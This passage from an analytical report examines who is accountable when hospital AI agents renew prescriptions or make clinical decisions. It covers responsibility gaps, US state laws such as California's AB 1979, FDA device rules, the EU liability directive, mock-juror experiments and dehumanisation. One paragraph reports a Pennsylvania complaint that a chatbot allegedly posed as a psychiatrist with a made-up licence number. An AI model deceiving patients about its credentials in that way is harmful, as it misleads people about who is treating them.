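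The second premise also fits current agents imperfectly. Their language models generally do not retrain themselves between patients. They change when the supplier releases a new version, so the supplier knows when they change. But a fixed model can still be hard to predict, as Claude Opus 5's skipped calculations showed.

Habli and colleagues apply the same conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis. It uses 48 features of a patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The doctor decides whether to follow the advice but cannot control how the software interprets the data, and would have even less control at A3. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved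 fully meets the traditional conditions for responsibility, and that developers and safety engineers should share the accountability.

However, Habli and colleagues state that losing control excuses people only if they were not reckless, and that ignorance excuses them only if they were not negligent. A hospital therefore cannot escape blame by deciding not to find out how its agent works. Before concluding that there is a responsibility gap, we should ask why nobody knew how the agent worked.

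### When staff take the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person blamed protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that they took most of the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

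LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians who sign off on an agent's proposals could end up in the same position as the people in Elish's cases. Without sign-off, the blame might fall on the doctor who supervises the service or the nurse who takes the patient's call. Elish's cases come from outside healthcare, so they do not show how often this would happen in hospitals, but some clinicians already expect it.

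*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* is a German study by Stefanie Mache and colleagues. Between November 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses by video for about 30 to 45 minutes each. They recruited through professional contacts and requests to 30 clinics and departments, and gave everyone a standard briefing on agentic AI first. From the transcripts they developed five themes:

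- Agents would organise work as well as assist with decisions.
- Automation would redistribute work rather than remove it.
- Staff would delegate actions without delegating responsibility.
- The effects on working conditions could be good or bad.
- Meaningful human control would depend on how the organisation supports it.

Physicians and nurses both expected to remain responsible for what an AI agent did. One physician did not think they could say "The AI did it, not me." A nurse said that a patient harmed by the AI would come to the staff, even if the staff had not made the decision. Physicians talked more about answering for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about having to notice and correct the agent's mistakes. One nurse worried about never being fully "done" with work, because the system would keep running in the background.

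These are mostly predictions, because agents of this kind were not yet in routine use where the participants worked. The briefing may also have influenced their answers, and the participants were volunteers. The study therefore does not show that hospitals will blame staff for agents' mistakes, but expecting blame could still explain some reluctance. A doctor who expects to take the blame for actions she never sees has a good reason to oppose letting an agent make decisions, even if it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

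Mache and colleagues argue that staff cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions they cannot adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. They would separate responsibility for the AI system, including selecting and monitoring it, from responsibility for decisions about individual patients.

Staff in a British study also wanted clinicians to remain responsible, but many wanted that responsibility shared. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews and focus groups with 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one National Health Service trust. Twenty-eight (70%) thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 must have held both views.

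One doctor, who signs treatment orders, asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. A developer was unsure whether giving a patient the wrong priority would count as a user's error or a fault in the algorithm. Clinicians were also concerned that the trust's process for investigating serious incidents did not include the AI's audit logs. Without those logs, an investigator will struggle to explain what the software did.

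The tools in this study assisted clinicians, so participants might have answered differently about an agent that acts alone. The paper is also not quite clear about what the 23 people meant. In its text, they share accountability with developers or the institution, but in a table, clinicians share it with the AI itself, which is a much stranger idea.

### When patients do not know whom to ask

Patients can demand an explanation only if they know there is something to explain. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that patients in sub-Saharan Africa often do not know this. Their concern is with diagnostic systems whose output leads to action without mandatory human review.

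In Tanzania, CAD4TB software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can work without a trained reader on site. In an early validation study there, it scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy. Given a random patient with tuberculosis and a random person without it, the software would rate the patient as more likely to have the disease 84% of the time. Some errors are therefore inevitable, and a patient wrongly cleared may go untreated and infect others. Brown and Yamoah write that patients are not told that AI has analysed their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check.

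In Ghana, mobile network operators and health platforms offer chatbots that assess symptoms and recommend whether to seek care. No clinician takes part, and users may not realise that an AI is assessing them. In Zambia, researchers have tested software that screens for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis. Brown and Yamoah find that this research establishes accuracy but does not address what patients knew or whether they had any recourse.

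Their paper is conceptual and includes no interviews with patients. Health workers may have told patients about the AI even when a published study does not mention it. The screening programs are also simpler than agents that plan several steps, although this matters little to a patient whose result no human reviews.

Brown and Yamoah want patients to receive a plain explanation in their own language and a way to request human review before anyone acts on the result. Human review could be expensive or slow where radiologists are scarce. Disclosure is much cheaper, since a health worker can tell the patient. It might also prevent some mistakes, because a patient who knows that software is handling her case may mention something missing from her record.

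### A correct renewal that harms the patient

In a hypothetical case, a 66-year-old woman takes diltiazem for high blood pressure. A scan at another hospital shows that her heart is pumping weakly, which makes diltiazem dangerous for her. A cardiologist there writes to her usual hospital to recommend a different drug. The letter arrives as a scanned document and waits in a queue for a clerk to add the diagnosis to her record.

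Eight days later, the letter is still in the queue when she asks for a refill. The hospital's agent checks her blood pressure, pulse and list of diagnoses, finds no reason to escalate, and renews the drug for three months, as its rules allow. The clerk adds the diagnosis the next day, but the change doesn't prompt the agent to review the completed renewal. Two weeks later, the woman is in hospital and struggling to breathe.

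| Party | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The agent reads the list of diagnoses but not scanned letters | Warned the hospital; made the agent ask about recent appointments and recheck renewals after a new diagnosis |
| Hospital | New diagnoses can take more than a week to reach the record | Shortened the queue or kept drugs like diltiazem off the agent's list |
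| Supervising doctor | A weak heart is a reason to stop diltiazem | Asked how up to date the records were before approving the rules |
| Record-keeper | An unread letter from a cardiologist was waiting | Dealt with urgent letters first, if told that an agent relied on the list |

None of them knew that this prescription would harm this woman, and if responsibility required that knowledge, nobody would be responsible. But each knew, or could have found out, part of what made the harm likely. The vendor knew that the agent could not read scanned letters, and the record-keeper knew about the queue. Neither fact is alarming on its own. The hospital was best placed to connect them because it had bought the agent and ran the records department. If it never asked, its ignorance was probably negligent, and negligent ignorance is no excuse under the limits that Habli and colleagues describe.

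The vendor's share of the blame depends partly on what it told the hospital. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* raises the question of who is responsible when AI products cannot do what their marketing promises. A vendor that had advertised its agent as reviewing the complete record would bear much more of the blame than one that had clearly warned about scanned letters.

Matthias would object that the hospital had only statistical knowledge. In a footnote, he writes that knowing how often a machine works well does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This seems to dismiss statistical knowledge too quickly. If one record in 200 lacks a recent diagnosis and the agent handles 40,000 renewals a year, it will renew about 200 prescriptions using incomplete records. The hospital cannot know which patients these will be, but it can decide whether to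 run the agent under those conditions. If it decides carelessly, patients can reasonably blame it.

Suppose instead that the letter was lost in the post. The vendor had explained the agent's limits, the hospital had checked how complete its records were, and the agent had asked the woman about recent appointments, but she forgot to mention the scan. It is then plausible that nobody at the hospital or the vendor is to blame.

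Even then, a doctor working from the same record might well have renewed the drug and been equally blameless, so the agent did not create the gap. But that doctor could have met the woman afterwards, explained what had happened and apologised. If an agent renewed the drug, the hospital has to choose someone to do this.

### Whether hospitals already answer for what nobody controls

Hospitals already answer for a good deal of harm that no single person controls, such as when several people carry out an operation together, a trainee treats patients at night while the senior doctor is at home, or an infusion pump fails. Hospitals do not usually tell patients in these cases that nobody is responsible, so it is fair to ask why harm caused by an AI agent should be different.

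*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses Ezio Di Nucci's view that responsibility stays with whoever chose to delegate the task. It also discusses Alex London's observation that medicine already tolerates opacity. Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements, and they prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

Lang and colleagues still believe the gap is real. They imagine a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI with a better record than his own. The AI is wrong, and the patient dies. One could say that the radiologist followed the accepted standard of care, but they reply that this assumes the standard is good enough, which is part of the dispute. One could also trace the decision back to him, but that shows only that he helped cause the death, not that he is to blame for it.

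These replies work well against the claim that someone is always to blame, but less well against the claim that someone can always answer for the harm. Giubilini argues that people who deny the gap are committed to the second claim, because they hold that doctors owe an explanation even for harm that was not their fault. He considers only cases where a human makes the final decision, but thinks his points plausibly extend to a health system that lets AI decide.

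The comparison with trainees and pumps also has limits. An agent cannot answer for itself as a trainee can, by explaining her thinking, apologising and learning from the experience. A pump cannot do this either, but its function is narrow, and Habli and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally defined such software tightly so that it behaves predictably. An agent has far more discretion. The hospital therefore has to keep a log of what the agent read and did, and give someone the authority to investigate its mistakes and stop it if necessary.

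A hospital may still be unable to correct the agent, because the vendor controls the software. Lang and colleagues propose that developers take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing their recurrence, while clinicians and their institutions explain the AI's recommendations to patients and answer for past harm. In the diltiazem case, the hospital would explain and apologise, and the vendor would make the agent recheck its renewals whenever a patient received a new diagnosis.

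That case would be easier to explain than the radiologist's, because anyone can understand that the agent could not read a letter that was in a queue. In the radiologist's case, nobody may ever know why the AI classified the tumour as benign.

The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on people volunteering. Lang and colleagues think that a company that refused its share of responsibility would be acting wrongly but not be blameworthy, so an injured patient could do little to persuade it. A hospital can reduce this problem if, before using the agent with patients, it agrees with the vendor on who will investigate errors and how quickly the vendor must fix them.

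### Whether authority requires someone to blame

If holding someone to account means blaming them, critics are right that sometimes nobody can be held to account for harm involving an agent, as when the cardiologist's letter was lost in the post. But it is then too strict to require that someone be accountable for every harm. Hospitals already give drugs that cause unpredictable reactions in a few patients, and often nobody is to blame for those reactions. A hospital that required someone to blame for every harm might reject an agent that injured fewer patients than its doctors did.

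If holding someone to account means getting an explanation, an apology and a serious attempt to prevent the same thing happening again, the first premise is much more convincing. But the second premise is then no longer true in general, because a hospital can arrange for someone to provide all three. The argument is therefore a good reason to reject delegation only where nobody has made those arrangements. For example, a hospital whose investigators cannot see the agent's logs is not ready to let it act alone.

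An organisation may still account for harm less well than a person would, because when responsibility is spread across a vendor, a records department and several committees, each can explain its own part without anyone explaining the whole. Hospitals could avoid this by naming one person to answer for each agent, with the authority to change its rules or turn it off. In the diltiazem case, that person might be the executive who approved the agent's list of drugs, but should not be the clerk or the nurse who happens to answer the phone.

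## What law, licensing and insurance allow

A hospital can make one executive answerable to patients for an agent's decisions, but that does not make the decisions lawful or determine who compensates an injured patient. In the United States, the states regulate the people who practise medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the products they use. An agent that prescribes without a doctor's approval does a doctor's work and is also a product, so a hospital has to satisfy both sets of rules.

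### Who may practise medicine

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports. In California, only a licensed human being may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Doctors there may use AI as a tool and may treat patients remotely if the care meets the usual standard. A Californian doctor can therefore approve a refill that an AI agent has queued.

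On 30 September 2026 the state's governor signed Assembly Bill 1979, which deals with agents more directly. From 1 January 2027, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that reminders and appointment bookings remain legal. An agent could tell a patient that her blood test is overdue, but renewing her lisinopril at A3 would probably break the law. A hospital might argue that an agent working within a doctor's written limits is not acting "independently". No court has ruled on that, because the law is not yet in force.

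The Californian law also requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs care. A hospital that gives clinicians ten seconds to sign off each AI recommendation may struggle to show that it has done so. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an overview by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that human review may offer little legal protection if it is nominal or the reviewer cannot change the recommendation.

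Other states have set narrower limits. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Delaware barred any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant. Maine barred mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions.

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Under the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it, so the law requires A2 for treatment plans. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits do not seem to cover psychiatrists.

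Holland & Knight counts seven states, including Illinois, that had banned or restricted AI therapy chatbots by November 2026. These laws differ a good deal. The Tennessee law that Silverboard and colleagues describe only stops companies from presenting AI as a licensed mental health professional.

Licensing boards can also apply older laws to AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against the company behind a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this the first such action by a state medical board. The company says its characters are fictional. A hospital's agent is unlikely to invent a licence, but in many states it may count as practising medicine if it offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment.

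Legislators have been more willing to let AI approve care than refuse it. Georgia will let health insurers use AI in prior authorisation from January 2027, but a licensed healthcare provider must review and approve any refusal. If the AI wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money, whereas a wrong refusal could harm the patient. Hospitals usually cannot divide clinical decisions this way, because renewing a drug and withholding it can both be dangerous.

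A few states are loosening their rules. Utah has suspended some of its licensing rules for selected companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. But states cannot waive federal law, so the FDA's rules on devices would still apply, and so would Medicare's rule that a practitioner with privileges must give or order all hospital care.

### When software counts as a medical device

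In 2016 Congress excluded some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

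The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and revised on 29 January, is final but not legally binding. In the FDA's view, software fails the third condition if its maker intends it to replace or direct a clinician's judgement. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its recommendations, and the agency also cites automation bias as a reason. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device.

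A program that shows a doctor the potassium result of 5.3 and recommends a one-month renewal could well meet all four conditions. If the program sent the prescription itself, it would fail the third and fourth, because no professional would receive the recommendation or review it.

The FDA is now more lenient about software that gives advice. Critics of its 2022 guidance, including the chairman of a Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions not found in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency now says it will not enforce device rules against otherwise eligible software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. This makes A1 products easier to bring to market but does not help A3 products, because the change covers only software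 that advises a clinician.

An agent that counts as a medical device can still be legal. Its maker can seek FDA authorisation, as makers of software that screens for diabetic eye disease have done. But LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. A hospital that wanted one would have to wait for clearance or use a product whose legal status is in doubt.

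### The bill that would let AI prescribe

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state concerned authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or authorises it.

H.R. 238, which LaRocco and colleagues say authorises AI to prescribe, is not law. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee the same day. It had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, and Modern Action still lists the referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although a member could reintroduce it.

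Even if Congress passed the bill, a hospital in Delaware or California would gain little unless its state changed its policy. The bill also leaves open who would pay if an AI prescriber harmed someone.

### Who pays after an injury

Permission to use an agent does not protect a hospital from lawsuits. Utah's agreements with companies, for example, suspend only the state's own enforcement of certain rules. They do not protect against liability or change the standard of care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

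*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) distinguishes several claims that an injured patient in the United States may have. In a malpractice claim, she must show that a doctor fell short of what a reasonably careful doctor would have done and that this caused her injury. Under vicarious liability, the hospital pays for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example in choosing equipment or running its records department. In a product liability claim, she must show that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or an inadequate warning.

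In the diltiazem case, the hospital renewed the woman's drug while the cardiologist's warning was still in a queue. The table compares her claims if a doctor had approved the renewal with her claims if the agent had acted alone.

| Claim | With a doctor's sign-off | Without sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Against the doctor who approved the renewal, if the review was careless | Against the doctor who approved the agent's rules, if the rules were careless |
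| Hospital's liability for its staff | Covers a negligent doctor or clerk it employs | Covers the same people, but whether it extends to the agent is unsettled |
| Hospital's own negligence | Slow handling of urgent letters; too little time for review | Slow handling of urgent letters; letting the agent act on incomplete records |
| Product liability | Against the vendor, which can argue that the doctor should have caught the problem | Against the vendor, which can no longer point to a reviewing doctor |

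If a doctor signs off on the agent's proposal, the patient's malpractice claim depends on how he reviewed it. If he approved it without opening her record, she has a strong argument that he was careless. But if he read the record, found no sign of heart trouble and had no reason to look for a letter, he may have done all that the law requires. She would then need to show that the hospital was negligent in leaving the letter for eight days, or that the agent was defective.

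If no clinician had signed off on the agent's decision, the patient's lawyers would focus on the hospital's decision to let the agent act alone. In California after 1 January, they could add that the hospital had apparently broken AB 1979, and American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be held accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

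She might also argue that the hospital should answer for the agent as it would for an employee. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests that the law could treat AI as a subordinate. It also proposes that developers should be liable when an autonomous tool is used correctly, and clinicians when a tool only assists them. Current US practice is less favourable to doctors. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) says that physicians are generally held liable for negligence, while vendors' exposure is limited and hospitals may share the risk.

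Suing the vendor can be difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it is unsettled in the United States whether an agent counts as a product or a service. If a court considers it a service, the patient may have to prove that the vendor was careless. *Explainability matters* (2025) points out that a patient may sue the doctor or hospital instead, even when the software is at fault, because a defect is so hard to prove.

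*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that negligence and product liability law already supply the basic tools for harms caused by AI, though it acknowledges that some machine behaviour is hard to attribute to either the operator or the manufacturer. The diltiazem case supports the optimistic view, since each of the woman's claims has a recognisable legal basis. But a hospital deciding whether to delegate also wants to know how often it would lose and how much it would pay, which it cannot work out just from knowing that a claim has a legal basis.

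A doctor's sign-off may save a hospital less money than its managers expect, because a hospital that employs the doctor who approves the renewal will usually pay for that doctor's negligence anyway. The doctor has more to lose from signing, since a malpractice claim can damage a career even if the employer pays.

### Blame for following AI and for ignoring it

Doctors complain that they could be liable both for following bad AI advice and for ignoring good advice, which *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* calls a "double bind". As AI tools become more accurate, courts might find a doctor negligent for not using one, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

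In principle, doctors are legally liable for a bad outcome only if their decision was unreasonable. But American juries often decide what was reasonable, and researchers have tested how jurors might respond to AI.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment with about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks and were included in the analysis. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard 900 mg dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual 4,500 mg dose. The doctor either followed the advice or chose the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

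Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What happened | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
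|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose; doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised unusual dose; doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised unusual dose; doctor gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| AI advised standard dose; doctor gave unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one group of German physicians, which must be a misprint for 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

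In all four groups, respondents judged doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose more reasonable than those who rejected it. In 2020, Americans also judged a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice slightly more favourably than one who ignored the AI and gave the standard dose. That difference had disappeared by 2023. The penalty for rejecting advice to give the standard dose also fell, from 1.90 points to 0.71. The 2020 and 2023 samples came from different survey panels, so this is weak evidence that attitudes changed, but it suggests that the size of the effect can vary.

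In a study in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or signs of lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

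These mock jurors were less likely to side with the patient once they knew that AI makes mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. The effect was smaller in the lung cancer case, where AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this share fell from 63.5% to 56.4%.

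So doctors can face legal risk whether or not they agree with the AI, but these experiments suggest that disagreeing is riskier. This is a serious problem for sign-off, because a doctor who wrongly rejects a proposal leaves a record showing that the machine was right. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then have to undergo the extra tests.

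The same team found a possible remedy in a later experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. About 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's may therefore help doctors in court, although it did not clearly improve their accuracy in the study by Everett and colleagues.

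Participants in these experiments all read short written cases. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Lawyers still negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so the findings could matter in settlements too. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that surveys suggest the public mostly blames physicians for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. None of the experiments involved an agent acting alone, so it is hard to predict how jurors would react if there were no physician to blame.

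### Contracts and insurance

A vendor's contract can shift much of the cost of a patient's claim to the hospital. A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay the hospital, often to a multiple of the vendor's fees. An indemnity clause requires one side to cover the other's losses from certain claims. The patient has not signed the contract, so she can still sue both the hospital and the vendor.

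In an invented example, a vendor charges a hospital $200,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. A court awards an injured patient $2 million, finding the vendor 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. State law lets her collect the full amount from either defendant, and she collects it from the hospital. The hospital could otherwise seek $1.2 million from the vendor, but the cap limits it to $200,000, so it bears $1.8 million instead of $800,000.

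A contract may also require a clinician to review every output. If a hospital stopped that review, the vendor could argue that the hospital had broken the agreement and lost any right to indemnity. A hospital moving from A2 to A3 might therefore have to renegotiate its contract even if the software stayed the same.

Insurance could cover the $1.8 million, but a malpractice policy typically covers claims about professional services by the people and organisations it names. An AI agent is not a professional, and an insurer might dispute whether a prescription that no clinician approved was a professional service. Coverage depends on the policy's wording, including any exclusion for AI or for unlawful acts. A product or cyber policy might pay instead, or each insurer might say that another should pay. A hospital would be wise to get written confirmation of coverage from its insurers before delegating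 decisions to an agent.

Some legislators also seem to see liability as a problem. An Idaho bill to license AI medical services includes a liability waiver and guidance on insurance, according to BillTrack50. A waiver would lower the cost of delegating decisions to AI for whoever it protected, but injured patients could receive less compensation unless someone else paid.

Uninsured losses can outweigh the savings from delegation. If an agent handles 40,000 renewals a year and each would take a doctor three minutes to review, dropping the review saves 2,000 hours a year, or $300,000 at $150 an hour. One extra uninsured loss of $1.8 million every six years would cancel that saving, while one every 60 years would cost an average of only $30,000 a year. Insurers normally estimate such risks from past claims, but so few agents make decisions alone that there is little claims history.

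### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes much of the AI in medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require someone to approve each medical decision beforehand, so a hospital could in principle comply at A3. National laws on who may practise medicine would still apply.

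As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

The new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system learns after its release, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains. Strict liability means the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

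Under these EU rules, the woman in the diltiazem case would not have to argue that software is a product. She would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect harmed her, but the court would presume a defect if the vendor withheld technical evidence despite a court order to disclose it. Suing the vendor would therefore be easier than in the United States, and the hospital would be less likely to be her only realistic target.

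However, the directive covers producers, not the doctors or hospitals that use their products. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. If the agent had worked as documented and the failure had been the hospital's eight-day queue, the woman would still depend on her country's ordinary negligence law.

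### Whether licensing protects patients or incomes

Licensing rules limit who can sell medical care, so they can protect doctors' incomes as well as patients. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts a typical dermatologist visit at $150 to $300 and an acne-prescribing app in Utah at about $5 a month, plus the cost of medicines. Doctors who earn their living from such visits have a conflict of interest when they judge the app.

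The AMA gives safety as its reason for caution. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says AI tools can help but should not practise medicine on their own. If they do, he thinks they should be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and he doubts they can meet them.

The AMA also resists competition from other clinicians. Its *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reports the defeat of bills in five states that would have removed physician supervision or collaboration requirements for physician assistants, who are trained and licensed. This makes it less likely that the AMA's position on AI is only about the technology. But the AMA would also oppose such bills if it sincerely believed that patients need a doctor's training behind their care.

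Other professions have similar mixed motives. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored AB 1979 and argues that the bill leaves decisions about patients to licensed professionals. When Illinois restricted AI therapy, a social workers' association called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity", according to IDFPR (2025), the state's licensing department. Epic, which opposed AB 1979, also has an interest in the outcome because it sells AI tools to hospitals.

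The best argument against strict licensing is that some patients have no doctor. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by an emergency physician who has joined an AI company, describes patients who run out of essential medicines because they cannot get refills, and argues that most Americans are choosing between AI and no care. The physician supports regulation, but not rules that would prevent AI from giving even basic care. The argument is weaker for a hospital whose doctors can already review refill requests.

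*The AI Clinical Services Act*, a model law from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, would license AI services according to their autonomy and the seriousness of the condition. Iowa's bill follows this model. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reports that a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group opposes the bill because he wants a trained human as a safety check. The evidence that clinicians miss many AI errors weakens his argument, but it does not show that patients would be safer without the check.

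Doctors' self-interest cannot fully explain hospitals' reluctance. Executives have set strict limits themselves, even though they would save money if agents needed less of doctors' time. The California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, opposed AB 1979 unless legislators amended it. They may have wanted to keep the option of delegating later, although the Medical Board's analysis does not give their reasons.

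A rule can protect patients even if its supporters profit from it. The American Medical Association (AMA) says AI should earn its authority through evidence, and this principle offers a way to test the association's motives. If an agent matched doctors in good trials of routine prescription refills and the AMA still opposed letting it work alone, protecting doctors' incomes would become a much more convincing explanation.

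## The fear that care will be dehumanised

Some people would not want a machine to decide about their care even if it matched doctors in good trials and the law let it work alone. Kathy Azeez-Narain limited agents at Hoag partly out of respect for patients' humanity, a concern that better accuracy would not remove.

Dehumanisation means treating patients or staff as interchangeable cases, or removing human contact from care. People who worry about it may have quite different things in mind:

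- An agent will treat a patient as a standard case and overlook what is particular about her.
- She will no longer deal with a person.
- She will lose her say in the decision.
- Doctors and nurses will become attendants of a machine.

Any of these can happen without the others. A kind nurse can spend half an hour with a patient while following a rigid protocol, and software could fit a dose to that patient very precisely without anyone speaking to her.

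The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), distinguishes two ways of denying that someone is fully human. People may liken others to animals, by denying them self-control, refinement and moral sense. This is typical of ethnic hatred and often comes with disgust. Or they may liken others to objects or machines, by denying them warmth, emotion, individuality and a will of their own. This usually comes with indifference, and Haslam finds it mainly in writing about technology and medicine. Long before hospitals had AI agents, critics of modern medicine complained that human doctors standardised patients, neglected their experience in favour of measurements, and acted on them while they stayed passive.

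In Haslam's theory, dehumanisation doesn't require hostility. A doctor who calls a patient "the hip in bed nine" may still wish the patient well. The theory concerns how people see one another, so it applies awkwardly to software, which may have no view of patients at all. But the managers who write an agent's rules can treat patients as interchangeable.

### Being treated as a standard case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people resisted medical AI even when it was as accurate as a human. They traced this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine is less able than a person to take account of someone's particular characteristics and circumstances. The resistance was stronger in people who considered themselves more unusual. The worry did not produce resistance when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or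 when the AI only supported a human's decision.

The result for AI that only supports a human is a reason to keep agents at A1 or A2. But the result for personalised care suggests that an agent could decide alone without provoking this fear if patients believed it took their circumstances into account.

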